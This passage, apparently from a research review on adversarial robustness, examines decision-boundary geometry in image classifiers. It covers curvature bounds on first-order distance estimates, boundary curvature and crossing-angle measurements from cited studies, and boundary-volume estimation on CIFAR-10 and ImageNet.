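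In 2018, Ding and colleagues wrote that a global Lipschitz constraint is often so strong that it harms accuracy, and that methods using one had not yet achieved strong robustness. Brau and colleagues describe steady progress since then, with more expressive layers. The training loss probably causes part of the difficulty. An image at distance 0.1 from the boundary can have a score of at most 0.1, so its cross-entropy is at least 0.64 even if the network classifies it correctly, only slightly below the 0.69 for a score of zero. Getting a difficult image barely right therefore reduces the loss only a little, and moving the boundary farther from the easy images may reduce it more.

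### How far curvature can mislead the estimate

An ordinary network comes with no such relationship, and the gap-to-gradient ratio is only a first-order estimate of the distance. How wrong it can be depends on curvature and distance together. Let H be the largest rate at which the gradient of the logit gap changes near the input, divided by the gradient's length at the input. If d is the true ℓ2 distance to a tie, the ratio differs from d by at most Hd²/2, a relative error of at most

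Hd/2.

This is because the gap can fall by at most Gd + GHd²/2 over a distance d, where G is the gradient's length at the input. It has to fall to zero at the boundary, so the gap divided by G is at most d + Hd²/2. The lower limit follows in the same way from moving straight down the gradient. The steepening gap 3 − 2t − t² (H = 1, d = 1) reaches its limit exactly, with an error of 50%, and so does the flattening gap 3 − 2t + t²/4 (H = 0.25, d = 2), with an error of 25%.

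Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report the figures needed for a rough calculation on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Average relative curvature | Median ℓ2 perturbation | Hd/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| Adversarial training with DDN | 4.3 | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training with SuperDeepFool | 1.7 | 1.01 | 0.8 |

The adversarially trained networks are 17 to 45 times less curved, but their boundaries are 8 to 11 times farther away, so the possible relative error shrinks by a factor of only two to four. The calculation uses the average curvature at the images instead of the maximum on the way to the boundary, and it assumes that both measurements used the same ordinary network. Still, it suggests that the estimate's numerical value can be badly wrong even on robust networks.

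This is compatible with the high rank correlations. If curvature makes the estimate 50% too large for every image, the order of the images stays the same.

### The shape of the boundary

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines the curvature of the boundary itself by taking, at each boundary point, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature is one divided by the smallest radius among these balls. This single worst-case number doesn't show how curvature varies with direction. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that near natural images the boundary is almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and that different images share the curved directions. A two-dimensional slice through an image can therefore show either a flat or a highly curved boundary, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates.

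Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated the boundary curvature of networks using only their predicted labels. The method fits a circle, within one plane, to the boundary between successive points of an attack. A curvature of 1 means the circle's radius equals the length of the current perturbation. On ImageNet, average curvature was between 26 and 31 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 1.2 and 10.6 for three ℓ∞-robust ones. On CIFAR-10, it was between 0.5 and 4.9 for an ordinary network and below 0.5 for seven robust ones.

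At every perturbation length Sun tested, the ordinary network had a more curved boundary than all of these robust networks. The evidence that boundaries get flatter as robustness increases is weaker, since one ℓ2-robust CIFAR-10 network had a flatter boundary than a more robust one at all five lengths. The CIFAR-10 measurements also used perturbations of length 1 to 6, while the nearest boundary of an ordinary network is typically about 0.1 away. The measurements therefore describe parts of the boundary that a good minimum-norm attack would never reach.

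### The angle of crossing

The shortest ℓ2 perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's perturbations were far from perpendicular on the larger CIFAR-10 networks. SuperDeepFool's came closer, with average cosines of 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, according to Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. These are still about 44 and 37 degrees from the perpendicular. On a flat boundary, the true distance would be the perturbation's length times the cosine, so a cosine of 0.80 would mean that the perturbation was 25% longer than necessary. Curvature makes the real excess harder to calculate, but these angles suggest that even the best attack in that comparison often missed the nearest boundary point.

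*Persistent Classification* (2024) measured the angles at which straight lines cross the decision boundary. To find the perpendicular without relying on the network's gradient, it projected samples near each crossing onto the boundary and used the direction in which they varied least. Lines between test images crossed obliquely, as did lines from test images to adversarial examples, though the latter came closer to a right angle. Bell's 2024 dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, presents the same measurement, so it is not independent confirmation.

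An oblique crossing can also be a sign that the gap-to-gradient ratio at the image is a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary. If the gradient of the logit gap kept the same direction all the way to the boundary, an attack that followed it would cross at a right angle. If the gradient turns on the way, the ratio relies on the slope in a direction that differs from the shortest path to the boundary.

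Attack losses can also distort measurements of the boundary's size. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the boundary's surface area by sampling random points and counting how many lie within a small distance of it. In convolutional networks on three image datasets, smaller boundaries were associated with higher accuracy, but the pattern was less stable in fully connected networks. They use the fast gradient sign method with cross-entropy to decide whether a point is close enough to count. In networks trained for too long, many of the computed gradients were zero away from the data, so the attack could miss a boundary within range. Burfitt and colleagues recommend a different attack for such regions, but switching to the margin loss might be enough.
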